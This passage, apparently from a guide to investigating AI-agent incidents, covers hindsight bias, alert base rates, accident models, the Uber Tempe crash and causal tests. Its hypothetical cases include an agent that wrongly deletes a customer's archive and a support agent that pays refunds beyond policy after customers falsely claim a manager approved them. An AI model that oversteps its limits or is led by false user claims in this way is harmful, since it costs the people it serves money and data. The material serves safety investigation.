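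The investigator then lists the options open to each person at the time, with their drawbacks. An on-call engineer may not have had the authority to switch the agent off, even if that looks like the only sane choice afterwards. The list should also include asking someone for more information, an option people easily leave out. For each decision, the investigator should write down at least one way events could plausibly have ended without harm, since writing out the alternatives seems to help more than being told to imagine them.

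The investigator then needs to count the similar alerts that proved harmless, and to find reviewers who will judge the decision before they learn the outcome. Ten engineers from another team could each receive 30 alerts from the same month, including the one in question, and mark the ones they would open. Nobody should tell them about the incident. If they are bound to hear of it, the investigator can borrow Caplan and colleagues' design and give half of them a version in which the job turned out to be harmless. The difference between the two groups' answers roughly shows how much the outcome affects their judgement.

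### One alert among 809

Suppose the filing company's agent runs 40,000 clean-up jobs a month, and 10 of them delete something the customer wanted to keep. The monitoring software flags 9 of those 10. It also flags 2% of the other 39,990 jobs, which is about 800. The engineers therefore receive about 809 alerts a month, and the chance that any one of them points to a harmful job is:

9 / (9 + 800) ≈ 1.1%

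After the loss, people can easily confuse the chance that an alert came from a harmful job with the 90% chance that a harmful job will set off an alert. The first is only about 1 in 90, so someone who closed every alert unread would usually be right.

That does not show that closing them was reasonable. Suppose a proper check takes 20 minutes of an engineer's time and costs $20. Under Hand's formula, checking is worthwhile when $20 is less than 1.1% of the loss that a successful check would prevent, which means a loss of more than about $1,800. The engineer's decision was defensible if customers can restore most deleted files and the average loss is $500, but if the average is $10,000, somebody should have been checking every alert. The calculation has to use the average loss that the company could have estimated at the time. Using the value of the accounting firm's tax returns would reintroduce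 hindsight.

Even at $10,000, the engineer may not be the person to blame. The software produces about 27 alerts a day, which take nine hours to check. If her manager gave her the alerts on top of a full day's work, the company had already decided that nobody would read most of them, and the investigation should turn to whoever made that decision.

The answer also depends on which alerts count as similar. Suppose this one showed 6,000 deleted files. If 20 alerts that month showed more than 5,000, and 4 of those jobs were harmful, the chance of harm was 20%, and closing the alert unread is much harder to defend. An investigator who knows the outcome could keep narrowing the group until it contained little besides the harmful job. The company's lawyers would prefer to count all 809. It is probably fairest to define the group by what the engineer's screen showed, before looking up how any of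 the alerts turned out. The same applies to real alerts, including the early one OpenAI had to decide on in the Hugging Face incident.

### Searching the logs afterwards

AI agents often leave far more detailed records than human workers. A transcript can list every command an agent ran and text the model wrote before running it. After the loss, an investigator can search the transcripts for "same name" and find the agent's mistake in seconds. Eleven days earlier, somebody would have had to know which of 40,000 jobs to open and what to look for. The fact that the line was in the company's records does not mean anyone there knew about it.

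As a check, investigators can run the same search on jobs that went well. Files with the same name are often copies, so the agent may have written the same remark in 3,000 harmless jobs. The remark would then have been a poor warning, even though it describes the cause of the loss exactly. The company should still fix the behaviour. Investigators can use everything they now know to recommend changes, but not to judge people who knew less at the time.

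Investigators can make the same mistake when they apply old policies. Hugh and Dekker describe a surgeon whose diabetic patient lost a leg to an infection. An expert for the patient cited a handbook and said the surgeon should have added another antibiotic at the start. The handbook's advice was sound for the later stages of such infections, but different bacteria usually cause the early stages, and the surgeon's first choice of drugs suited those bacteria. Someone investigating an AI incident could just as easily apply a company manual's line about reviewing "anomalous deletions" to an alert that nobody at the time would have called anomalous.

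Readers of a finished report can look for signs of hindsight bias. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether language models can find triggers of bias in news articles, includes among those triggers phrases such as "they should have known" and the selective citation of early warnings. A report that quotes one alert without giving the number of others should arouse suspicion.

A language model could read all 40,000 transcripts, but it may have the same trouble with hindsight. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) cites a 2024 study in which models judging legal responsibility showed much larger hindsight effects than people do. Nakayashiki also tested the lessons that models draw from failures. In 256 invented settings, an agent had chosen the more reliable of two tools and the tool had failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from that run, and a fresh session of the same model,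 which could see the full reliability record, then chose a tool for the next run. Across 11 models, the fresh sessions picked the less reliable tool 11.6% of the time after reading the lesson, compared with 0.4% after reading an irrelevant note.

Telling the model to judge the decision only on what was known beforehand reduced the figure to 7.5%. It fell to 3.1% when the model received the same instructions after successes and failures, including an invitation to say if nothing needed to change. These were artificial tasks, and five of the models showed little or no effect. Still, report forms for human investigators could offer the same option, since a compulsory "lessons learned" box more or less guarantees that investigators will write one down.

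Letting a model check the facts for itself may not be enough to prevent bias. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), an AI judge received a false message, supposedly from an expert, that a database transfer had gone wrong. The judge inspected the results and confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but still marked the transfer as failed. This is confirmation bias rather than hindsight bias, but a file labelled "archive deletion incident" could plausibly have a similar effect.

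AI reviewers have one practical advantage over people. An investigator can open a fresh session, supply only the records up to the moment of the decision, and repeat the exercise hundreds of times. Withholding the outcome is safer than telling the model what happened and asking it to ignore that. The method works less well for famous incidents, which the model may have been trained on or may find with a search tool.

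### When "it seemed reasonable at the time" is an excuse

Guarding against hindsight could let a negligent company off. In *Finding Error*, the law professor Chris Sanchirico (2003) argues that it is rational to treat a bad outcome as evidence of what somebody else knew if that person may have been well placed to know the risk and may now be unable or unwilling to reveal it. Both conditions could easily hold for an AI company with private logs that is facing a lawsuit. Baron and Hershey largely agree, writing that when the outcome is the only information available, a badly made decision is a reasonable first hypothesis.

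Investigators should try to get the logs, because once reviewers have everything the engineer had, the outcome adds no evidence about what she knew. If the company withholds its alert history, the investigator can report the refusal and need not assume that the missing numbers would have helped the company.

A harder objection is that judgements made in advance can be wrong too. The flood experiment shows that the committee and the jurors disagreed, but not which of them was right, and Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that people may underestimate dangers that have not yet happened. People who work together can also get used to a danger, as Vaughan's shuttle engineers did. An investigator who asked only what the engineers believed at the time would have excused nearly all their decisions.

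So an investigator should ask what a competent person would have done with the information that was available or easy to get, even if the person involved sincerely believed something different. The law of New South Wales, as Hugh and Dekker describe it, protects professionals who acted in a way their peers widely accepted as competent at the time, unless the court considers the peers' opinion irrational. AI investigators will probably need that exception, because some common habits in supervising agents may be bad.

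Blind review can also count against the people under investigation. If nine out of ten engineers who don't know about the loss would have opened the alert, the company cannot dismiss the criticism as hindsight.

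## Choosing an accident model, and how far each one leads

Once investigators have worked out what people knew at the time, they still have to choose whose decisions to examine. Their accident model, or general picture of how accidents happen, guides that choice. An investigator who pictures an accident as a row of falling dominoes will look for the first one to fall, while one who pictures a company losing control of a dangerous process will look for whoever was supposed to control it. The two may stop tracing causes at different firms even when they have the same evidence.

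### Chains of events and five whys

The dominoes come from a model Heinrich published in 1931. *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* (Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, 2019) describes it as typical of a period when investigators looked for a root cause and an individual to blame.

The simplest method of this kind is "five whys", which the carmaker Toyota made famous. The investigator asks why the event happened, then asks why about each answer, and usually stops at the fifth. In the case of the deleted archive, the accounting firm lost its tax returns because the agent deleted them. The agent deleted them because it mistook files with the same name for copies, and the files had the same name because the firm names every client's return alike. By the fifth answer, the investigator is examining the firm's office habits and will probably recommend better file names. A colleague who began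 by asking why nobody could recover the files would trace the causes through the access key to the storage supplier's default setting. Both would have used the method correctly, but it has no step for combining their chains of causes.

A fault tree can hold several chains at once. The investigator puts the loss at the top and lists what it required, joining the items with AND if the loss needed all of them and with OR if any one was enough. Suppose K means that the key allows permanent deletion, C that nobody has to confirm, N that different files share a name, and M that the agent misreads its instructions in some other way. A tree for future losses might then be:

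Loss = K AND C AND (N OR M)

The smallest combinations that produce a loss, known as minimal cut sets, are {K, C, N} and {K, C, M}. Changing the key or restoring the confirmation step breaks both combinations, while renaming the files breaks only the first. A tree that records only what happened has no OR gates, so it cannot show this difference. Investigators should therefore add to the tree the other ways the loss could have happened.

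Sequential Timed Event Plotting (STEP) gives each person or machine a row on a chart, with time running across it. The investigator then works backwards from the end to check for gaps. The chart does not cover managers, regulators or government. All these methods suit an incident with good logs, but Stanton and colleagues warn that they steer investigators towards faulty components and human error.

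### Swiss cheese

Reason pictured several layers of defence between a hazard and the people it could hurt. Each layer has holes, like a slice of Swiss cheese, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are mistakes by those directly doing the work, and others are latent conditions. The filing company's confirmation step, the limits on its access key and the developer's tests were all layers that should have protected the archive.

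Reason never meant the picture to be a detailed method, so others based methods on it. In the Human Factors Analysis and Classification Scheme (HFACS), which began in aviation, investigators sort failures under four headings: unsafe acts, the preconditions for those acts, supervision and organisational influences. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) has used its own version since 2002. Its investigators start from the event and work up through individual actions, local conditions and risk controls to organisational influences.

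Investigators using these methods tend to stop at the company's senior management. HFACS originally had no heading for regulators or government, although later versions add one. Some critics complain that applying Reason's Swiss cheese model rigidly leads investigators to blame senior managers for the whole accident and overlook the front line. Reason himself later had doubts about pursuing remote causes.

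A bigger dispute is whether the Swiss Cheese Model is out of date. Underwood and Waterson (2013), in *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis*, report that Dekker, Hollnagel and the safety engineer Nancy Leveson all consider it a sequential model that oversimplifies how the parts of a system interact. Reason and his co-authors replied in 2006 that they had never intended a sequence. The holes stand for conditions at different levels that happen to coincide, and nobody on the front line needs to have made a mistake. This seems a fair defence of the idea, though the drawing, with its single arrow passing through the slices, suggests a sequence.

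### AcciMap

Rasmussen introduced AcciMap in 1997. He thought that many people set up an accident over time through their normal efforts to do their jobs, and that an ordinary variation in somebody's behaviour then triggers it. He illustrated the method with an oil truck that crashed and spilled its load into a reservoir.

The investigator first lists everyone who shared responsibility for safety, sometimes on a separate Actor Map. The main chart has six levels, with government at the top, followed by regulators and associations, company management, technical and operational management, the physical events and people's activities, and finally equipment and surroundings. At each level the investigator writes down what people decided, did or failed to do, and draws arrows from each entry to whatever it affected.

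For the deleted archive, the shared file names would go at the bottom and the deletion just above them. The removal of the confirmation step, the developer's test budget and the legislature's abandoned bill would go higher, in that order, with the bill at the top. The arrows would show that the bill affected the deletion only through the developer.

AcciMap has investigators trace causes as far up as government, and some versions add national and international committees. Its weakness is that an investigator may see a blank level as unfinished work and fill it with a condition common to every accident that year. The chart also shows decisions more clearly than the reasons for them. Since AcciMap has no standard list of causes, the result depends heavily on who draws it.

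### STAMP and CAST

Leveson's Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP) treats safety as a problem of control. A safety constraint is a condition that must hold, such as "the agent must not permanently delete the only copy of a file". A controller is any person, organisation or machine that is supposed to enforce a constraint. Each controller gives instructions to the level below, receives feedback, and relies on a process model, which is its understanding of what it controls. An accident happens when the controllers fail to enforce a constraint.

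CAST, or Causal Analysis based on STAMP, turns this into an investigation in nine steps:

1. Identify the system and the hazard.
2. Write down the safety constraints.
3. Draw the controllers, with their instructions and feedback.
4. Establish the events just before the loss.
5. Analyse the physical failure.
6. Work up through the higher controllers.
7. Examine how they communicated and coordinated.
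8. Look for changes over time.
9. Make recommendations.

In the sixth step, the investigator records each controller's responsibilities, its unsafe decisions, the context, and why those decisions made sense to it. The filing company's product manager was responsible for safe deletion and removed the confirmation step. She believed the step only annoyed customers, because she received complaints but no figures on cancelled deletions. A CAST investigator would recommend sending her those figures, a remedy that might not be apparent from an AcciMap arrow.

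Automated controllers have process models too, so the agent can have its own entry. Its process model apparently treated files with the same name as copies, and nothing in its feedback showed that their contents differed. An investigator has to infer this from the agent's actions and the data it received, not from the explanation it gave afterwards.

Investigators using CAST tend to stop at the last party responsible for controlling the hazard. The legislature could qualify, because it can require tests. A competitor's product launch doesn't control the hazard, so it would appear only as context for the developer's decision. This usefully limits how far investigators trace commercial pressure. But Stanton and colleagues note that STAMP, the model behind CAST, assumes a hierarchy, and firms that share customers and software often have no clear one.

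### FRAM

Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) assumes that people and machines never do a task exactly the same way twice, and that this variation is normal and necessary. Several small variations can occasionally reinforce each other and produce a large effect, which he compares to resonance. Hollnagel denies that an accident has a root cause if every part of the system performed within its usual range, because there is no failed part to find. He and Macleod argue in an article for IChemE that linear models no longer suit modern process plants and that causal reasoning is not sufficient either.

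The investigator lists the system's functions, such as "request a clean-up", "identify duplicates" and "delete files". They then describe how each function normally varies and find where the output of one affects another. Finally, they recommend ways to monitor or reduce the unwanted variation.

In the archive case, office managers often write short requests, firms often name files alike, and agents often finish jobs without asking. A FRAM analysis would explain how these habits combined that day, and the investigator could stop once that explanation was complete. The method has no hierarchy of levels to trace causes through, and Stanton and colleagues criticise it for leaving out government and regulators. It also fits some of the facts badly. Somebody decided to remove the confirmation step, and calling that decision "variability" makes it harder to ask who should reverse it.

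### What the manuals tell investigators to look for

Few investigators choose among these models for each investigation, and they usually follow their organisation's manual. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) examined eight investigation manuals and found that all used "complex linear" models, a group that normally includes the Swiss cheese model. The manuals generally covered people, technology, organisation and information. The causes investigators found reflected the model's assumptions and typically became specific problems to fix.

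None of the eight manuals would have led an investigator to ask Hollnagel's question about how normal variations combined. The study is good evidence of what organisations tell investigators to look for, but it did not test whether a different manual would change what they find. The Scandinavian rail reports suggest that it might not change much.

### Three analyses of the Grayrigg derailment

Underwood and Waterson compared an ATSB analysis, an AcciMap and a CAST analysis of one train crash. On 23 February 2007, an express train derailed at a set of points near Grayrigg in north-west England. One passenger died, and 28 passengers and two crew members suffered serious injuries. The bars that held the moving rails in position had failed one after another. A local manager had volunteered to inspect the track five days before the crash but forgot to check the points. No one at a meeting the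 next day noticed the omission, and staff recorded the inspection as complete.

All three analyses went well beyond the manager's lapse, connecting it to restricted track access and to how Network Rail, which ran the railway's infrastructure, managed maintenance. The ATSB chart separated local events and conditions most clearly, while the AcciMap gave more detail about decisions at different levels of the organisation. The CAST analysis added each party's responsibilities and the feedback it received, which the other two mostly left implicit. It took about twice as long and filled several documents, while each of the others fitted on a single chart.

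Underwood and Waterson concluded that the Swiss cheese model remains a viable basis for investigating complex accidents. Their results support a narrower conclusion, because they used the ATSB's improved method and had to add a sixth level for the regulator.

The three analyses also ran out of evidence at much the same point, because they all relied on the official report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch. The report contained nothing to put on the AcciMap's government level, and too little history to show whether Network Rail's reorganisations since 2002 had made an accident more likely. An accident model can prompt an investigator to ask about government, but someone still has to collect the evidence needed to answer.

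### The Tempe crash

The best-documented comparison involving an AI system concerns an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The car's software, which sorted objects into a few categories and predicted their paths, has little in common with today's AI agents, but the case is still unusually useful because so much evidence about it has been published. Most of the facts come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

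Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road at about 10 pm, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system approached at about 45 mph. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detected Herzberg, and the system classed her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 | The system classed her as an unknown, stationary object. |
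| 4.2 to 2.7 | It switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown". |
| 2.6 | It classed her as a bicycle, and soon predicted that she would travel along the next lane. |
| 1.5 | It classed her as unknown again and planned to steer around her. |
| 1.2 | It predicted a collision with a bicycle and held off braking for one second. |
| 0.2 | It sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually. |
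| 0.02 | Vasquez began to steer. |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and she died at the scene. Uber's software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's category, so it kept treating her as something that had just appeared. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. They had added the one-second delay because they feared false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently.

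A rough calculation shows how much the lost positions mattered. When the system recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 19.3 metres a second and had about 22 metres left. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, so even with full braking at once the car needed:

v² / 2a = 19.3² / (2 × 7) ≈ 27 metres

The car had about 50 metres left 2.6 seconds before impact and could have stopped in about 42, even with Uber's limit on how quickly the brakes could be applied. A system that had stored Herzberg's earlier positions and detected that she was crossing could therefore probably have stopped in time. Uber later simulated the crash with revised software, which braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided her.

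Volvo's own emergency braking might also have prevented the death, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

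Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the phone, including about five of the last six seconds. The Board found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

Uber had made such inattention more likely. In the autumn of 2017, it gave one person in each car the work that two had done. Vasquez had since completed the same route 73 times with the system driving. Uber had cameras facing its drivers but rarely checked the recordings, and the Board found no sign that anyone had reviewed hers. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers who checked some recordings caught 18 drivers breaking the phone policy, so Uber had evidence of the danger before the fatal crash.

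The Board determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It listed three contributing causes at Uber: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers, and a lack of measures against the complacency that comes from watching a reliable machine. It attributed all three to a poor safety culture. It also listed as contributing causes Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing.

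The Board discussed the software's failures at length in its findings but did not name them in its statement of probable cause. It made six recommendations to Uber, Arizona, the federal road safety regulator and an association of state vehicle authorities. The Board asked for tighter controls on companies that test such cars, whereas the probable cause alone would lead a reader to expect advice about phones.

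Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, as Shepardson reported for Reuters. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Green writes in *Death By Uber 1* that Uber "escaped all liability". The criminal case went no further than the backup driver, even though the safety inquiry had found causes at her employer and in the state government.

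### Eight methods, one crash

Stanton and colleagues applied eight methods to the Tempe crash, and six of them show how much the choice of method can affect where an investigation stops tracing causes.

| Method | Highest level it reached | What it showed most clearly |
|---|---|---|
| STEP | Uber's engineers | The order of events, from the car's departure at 9:14 pm |
| Fault tree | Uber's engineering decisions and work schedules | The conditions that combined to allow the crash |
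| HFACS | Uber's management | Failures under standard headings, ready to compare with other crashes |
| FRAM | Uber's engineers | Seven of 13 functions that had not performed as safety required |
| CAST | International standards | Missing controls, including Volvo's agreement that Uber could disable its safety system |
| AcciMap | International standards | 39 decisions, actions and events, and the links between them |

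The other two methods were a bow-tie diagram and a network analysis. The diagram set out the threats, the defences that should have stopped them and the consequences. The network analysis, a type Stanton had helped to devise, showed failures in 9 of 16 tasks, 8 of 26 pieces of information and 5 of 19 parties.

All eight analyses included Uber's decision to disable Volvo's emergency braking, but they differed more on the causes of that decision. The fault tree traced it to the engineers' fear of erratic braking, and the HFACS analysis to the company's failure to spot risky behaviour in its test programme. The AcciMap went as far as the lack of standards for testing self-driving cars. The HFACS analysis classified the software's failure to identify Herzberg correctly as "technological environment", as if it were part of the surroundings. Someone investigating an AI incident under that heading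 could easily fail to ask how the developer had trained or designed the system.

Stanton and colleagues recommended AcciMap, which they rated best overall for coverage, soundness and practicality. The scores deserve some caution because one set of criteria came from the accident theory of Rasmussen, who developed AcciMap. Stanton and colleagues acknowledge that his method could be expected to do well on those criteria. They also rated the practical criteria themselves.

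Their AcciMap has another problem, which no accident model would have solved. The Board had not finished its inquiry, so they relied on its preliminary report and on news coverage. They believed that the road had no lighting, and one of their 21 recommendations was to improve the lighting. According to the Board's final report, its investigators had visited the site at the same time of night, four days after the crash, and found that the streetlights would have let the driver see Herzberg. An attractive chart can make a weak fact look as solid as the others, so investigators should mark the evidence for each box.

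Neither comparison shows how far independent analysts would agree. At Grayrigg, one researcher did two of the analyses and the other did the third, and they settled their differences through discussion. In the Tempe study, one team applied all the methods. Underwood and Waterson judged the reliability of the ATSB method and STAMP to be moderate and that of AcciMap to be low, but they based this mainly on the quality of the written guidance and did not test reliability. Stanton and colleagues found little evidence on the reliability of most of the eight methods. A proper test would have several analysts apply the same method to the same evidence without conferring, then compare the causes they identified.

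### Choosing a model for an AI incident

An investigator can choose a model sensibly without settling the academic dispute. Every inquiry needs a timeline, and for a small incident inside one company with complete logs, adding a fault tree is probably enough. Five whys is acceptable if the investigator asks why along every branch. Investigators should judge an incident's size by the harm it could have caused as well as the harm it did. If an agent nearly deleted a hospital's records, the incident needs more than an hour's work, even if a backup saved them.

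An ATSB or HFACS analysis is a good choice when a serious incident lies mostly within one organisation and investigators can interview its staff. The standard headings are especially useful to a company that investigates dozens of incidents a year and wants to compare them. The company would have to add headings for AI, though, so that training and testing are not lumped together under "technological environment".

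AcciMap is better for an incident that involves several firms. It works with uneven evidence, provided the investigator marks gaps as "no information" instead of guessing. For the PocketOS deletion, it would have shown the customer, the agent product, the AI developer and the cloud host in one diagram, whereas none of the published accounts showed all four together.

CAST is worth the extra time when the harm is severe and investigators can see the instructions, feedback and reasoning behind important decisions. It is also the most natural choice when an AI agent made some of those decisions, but without access to the developer, much of the agent's entry will be conjecture. FRAM suits incidents in which every part worked as intended, such as a loss caused by several agents that each followed their instructions. The Tempe evidence gives little reason to use FRAM alone when regulators or company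 policy may have contributed.

Organisations often keep one method for years. According to the foreword to *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods* (Hollnagel and Speziali, 2008), the Swedish nuclear industry had used the same one since the 1990s. Keeping one method makes reports easier to compare, but investigators may miss the same kinds of cause each time.

Combining two models can reduce that risk without doubling the work. For the deleted archive, the investigators have four parties to cover but full records from only one. They could draw an AcciMap of all four, then use CAST on the filing company and its agent. If they find a cause in the second analysis that would change a recommendation, they should keep investigating.

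## Testing each link and deciding when to stop

Investigators can use an accident model to identify possible causes, but they still have to find out whether each one made a difference. Suppose a clothing retailer has used another firm's language model to build a support agent that answers customers' messages and can pay refunds. The retailer accepts returns for 30 days, and only a manager may make an exception. Over one weekend, the agent pays 340 refunds, worth $51,000, on purchases more than 30 days old. Almost all of these customers had written that a manager had approved the refund, but no manager had.

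### The but-for test

Leplat and Rasmussen applied what lawyers call the but-for test to the lorry crash. Philosophers call the test counterfactual because it supposes something contrary to fact. The retailer's payment tool did not check purchase dates. If it had, it would have rejected all 340 refunds, so the missing date check passes the test.

The but-for test fails when two causes would each have been enough. One customer had bought a coat 60 days earlier and claimed that a manager had approved her refund. Before replying, the agent also opened an old help page that gave the return period as 90 days. If either the claim or the page had been missing, the agent would have relied on the other and paid. By the test, neither one caused the refund, yet the agent had no other reason to pay.

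Accident researchers often assume that every contributing factor was necessary. Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, attributed several disasters to many factors, each necessary and none sufficient alone. The agent, however, had more reasons than it needed, so not all of them were necessary.

Legal scholars repair the test by asking whether a factor was a necessary part of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the event. The retailer had stopped requiring staff to approve refunds under $200, so two such sets were present when the agent refunded the coat:

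{false claim, no date check, no staff approval}

{old help page, no date check, no staff approval}

The false claim counts as a cause because the rest of its set would not have produced a refund without it. The old page counts for the same reason. The missing date check belongs to both sets, so it also passes the ordinary but-for test. The retailer can use the sets to compare remedies too. Neither deleting the old page nor making the agent more sceptical would have prevented the refund on its own, but a date check would have.

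Every condition in a set must actually have been present. If the logs show that the agent opened the page only after it had paid, the page did not cause the payment, even if it could have done so had the agent opened it earlier.

### Why-Because Analysis

*Root Cause Analysis* (Ladkin, 2012) describes Why-Because Analysis, which applies the but-for test to one link at a time. The analyst collects facts, chooses the event to explain and looks for its immediate causes. For each candidate cause, the analyst imagines a world as similar as possible to the real one, but without that candidate. If the event would not have happened in that world, the analyst adds the candidate to a graph, with an arrow to the event. The analyst then looks for the causes of those causes in the same way.

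A completeness test works in the opposite direction. The analyst supposes that the event had not happened and asks whether at least one of its listed causes would have been missing. If all the listed causes could have been present without the event, the list is too short. The analyst then has to find more facts, or add an assumption and label it as one.

This second test would expose the problem in the coat example. Neither the claim nor the old page passes the but-for test, so the graph at first contains only the missing date check and the missing approval. The check and the approval were missing all weekend, even for customers who received nothing, so their absence alone cannot explain the refund. The analyst could fill the gap with a combined fact, such as "the agent had at least one reason to think a refund was due".

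According to Ladkin, graphs of airline accidents typically contain 30 to 120 facts, and a beginner with the right software can produce a passable first analysis within two hours. But beginners find it hard to pick the relevant facts out of a written account. The method also has no categories for technical, human or organisational causes, so it offers little help in choosing remedies.

The method also doesn't settle where to stop. Ladkin defines a root cause as a necessary factor with no earlier cause once the analyst has applied a stopping rule, so the root cause depends on which rule the analyst chooses.

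The but-for test also lets in causes that nobody would want in a report. Ladkin imagines seeing smoke near his house, cycling off in a hurry and puncturing a tyre on some nails. Without the smoke, he would have watched the road or not gone that way. He finds it absurd to call the smoke a cause of the puncture, but the smoke would pass his own counterfactual test. An investigator therefore needs a further reason to include a cause or leave it out.

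### The Australian tests

Michael Walker and Kym Bills set out a fuller procedure in the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* (2008). The bureau's investigators test each possible factor for existence, influence and importance.

The test for existence is whether the factor was present. Investigators look for direct observations, symptoms, and any evidence they would expect to find but have not. The ATSB warns them against circular arguments, such as inferring poor training from a lack of knowledge and then using the poor training to prove the lack of knowledge. Someone investigating the refunds could easily make the same mistake by inferring that the model is too trusting because it paid them, then using that to explain why it paid them. The investigator needs separate evidence that the model is too trusting, perhaps from other products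 that use it.

Next, the investigator tests whether the factor influenced the accident or another factor already on the list. The investigator checks whether it was present at the right time and place, whether it was strong enough to have that effect, and whether something else explains the facts equally well. It also helps to know whether the problem goes away when someone removes the factor. If a navigation instrument recovers as soon as a passenger switches off an electronic device, the device was probably interfering with it.

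A factor may deserve attention even if nobody can show it had any influence. The ATSB gives the example of a crew whose tiredness may not have affected the flight. If the company's rosters demand excessive hours, investigators should still look into them. A factor that passes the tests for existence and influence is a "contributing safety factor". Investigators report a factor that existed and is important, but had no demonstrated influence, under a different heading.

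For every key finding, investigators fill in a table listing each piece of evidence, its strengths and weaknesses, and whether it supports or opposes the finding. They accept a factor as contributing only if it "probably" had an influence, which the bureau defines as a likelihood of more than 66%. The bureau first set the threshold at 75%, then lowered it after the UN's climate panel used 66% in 2007.

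The 66% applies to each link separately. Suppose a shift roster probably made a ship's first mate tired, and his tiredness probably led to the mistake that grounded the ship. If each link has a likelihood of 67%, the likelihood that the roster led to the mistake could be as low as:

0.67 × 0.67 ≈ 45%

An Australian coroner counts a factor only if it is more than 50% likely to have contributed to the death itself. A roster could therefore fail the coroner's test and still be a contributing factor for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB). The bureau accepts this because the most useful changes often involve factors far removed from the accident, where a direct connection is hardest to prove.

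The standard of proof therefore also works as a stop rule. The ATSB notes that Andrew Hopkins, who accepts a link if it is more likely than not, has traced accidents in several industries to high-level problems, while Ladkin, who demands near certainty, has seldom gone beyond the safeguards an organisation puts in place.

A fatal air crash near Lockhart River, Queensland, in May 2005 led to a dispute about this approach. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) traced the crew's actions back to the airline's safety management, and found that Australia's aviation regulator had missed the airline's problems partly because its oversight was weak. The regulator's chief executive did not accept that the regulator had caused the errors on the flight deck. The bureau had not claimed this, as its finding linked the regulator only to the airline's management.

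The regulator also argued that 66% might be too low and that the ATSB's accident model encouraged investigators to blame organisations. The state coroner thought a percentage was too precise for human behaviour, and the ATSB replied that the figure was only a guide to the meaning of "probable". According to AeroSafety World (2008), the coroner and the head of a government review still found most of the regulator's criticism unwarranted.

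The ATSB also used its standard to exclude plausible findings. Many experts might have thought it likely that the Lockhart River crew had worked together badly, but the ATSB did not list this as a contributing factor because there was no cockpit voice recording. The regulator's point about publicity was stronger. It accepted that testing each link suits an inquiry whose only aim is prevention, but saw virtually no hope of explaining such findings in a few seconds of radio or television.

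### Reason's doubts about remote causes

James Reason did more than almost anyone to make investigators look at management, but Larouzee and Le Coze quote his 1997 remark that "the pendulum may have swung too far" towards causes distant in time and place. In 1999 he asked how much looking at each kind of cause, from individual to societal, helps investigators understand an accident and predict and prevent the next one.

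He objected that many organisations share the same remote causes and have no accident. Nearly every company has commercial pressure and a limited budget, so these factors do not distinguish companies that are about to have an accident from the rest. The people who run the system usually cannot change these conditions either.

Young and colleagues, also quoted by Larouzee and Le Coze, warned more strongly in 2004 that rigid use of Reason's model could start "a desperate witch-hunt for the latent offenders". They later criticised the Australian report on a Boeing 747 that ran off a runway at Bangkok in 1999. The captain had cancelled a decision to abandon the landing. Young and colleagues considered this the most critical event, and none of the organisational causes in the report had influenced it.

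The ATSB replied that it had examined the captain's action but could not establish the reason for it. Four other crew actions had contributed, and investigators could trace those to conditions in the airline that might cause another accident. Much of the report covered these conditions, and the bureau credits the report with substantial safety improvements. The reply is a good defence of following the links that evidence supports, although it leaves the captain's action, the strangest decision of the flight, unexplained.

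Systems theorists such as Leveson, Hollnagel and Dekker argue more broadly that if accidents come from interactions between parts of a system, and each part may be ordinary, then many organisations will have the same parts and no accident. Reason himself came close to this view in 2006, when he and his co-authors argued that a front-line slip can fully account for an accident even when "fixing" the operator is not the right remedy. They thought long and uncertain connections to management could still offer a real opportunity for prevention.

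Some invented figures show how this could be true. Suppose 8,000 retailers share a condition that raises the yearly chance of a refund incident from 1% to 1.5%. In any year, 7,880 of them have no incident, so the condition is nearly useless for predicting who will. Yet removing it would prevent 40 incidents a year:

8,000 × (0.015 − 0.01) = 40

Many investigators have not gone as far as Reason feared, either. *It's time to step it up*, an article on patient safety, cites research showing that health-care investigators consistently look for deviations close to the event. *A holistic view of maritime navigation accidents and risk indicators* similarly criticizes analyses of shipping accidents for concentrating on the ship and the people aboard.

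But Reason's objection still holds in part, because an investigator who studies only the retailer that lost $51,000 cannot tell whether a condition raises the risk by half or not at all. To find out, the investigator would have to compare that retailer with others that had the same condition but no incident.

### Eight causes of the refunds

Suppose the investigators of the refunds draw up this list.

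| Cause | Who could change it |
|---|---|
| The agent believed customers who claimed to have a manager's approval. | Retailer |
| The model tends to accept what customers tell it. | Developer |
| In training, the developer rewarded answers that people found agreeable. | Developer |
| The developer was racing to match a rival's customer satisfaction scores. | Developer's executives |
| The payment tool did not check purchase dates. | Retailer |
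| An old help page gave the return period as 90 days. | Retailer |
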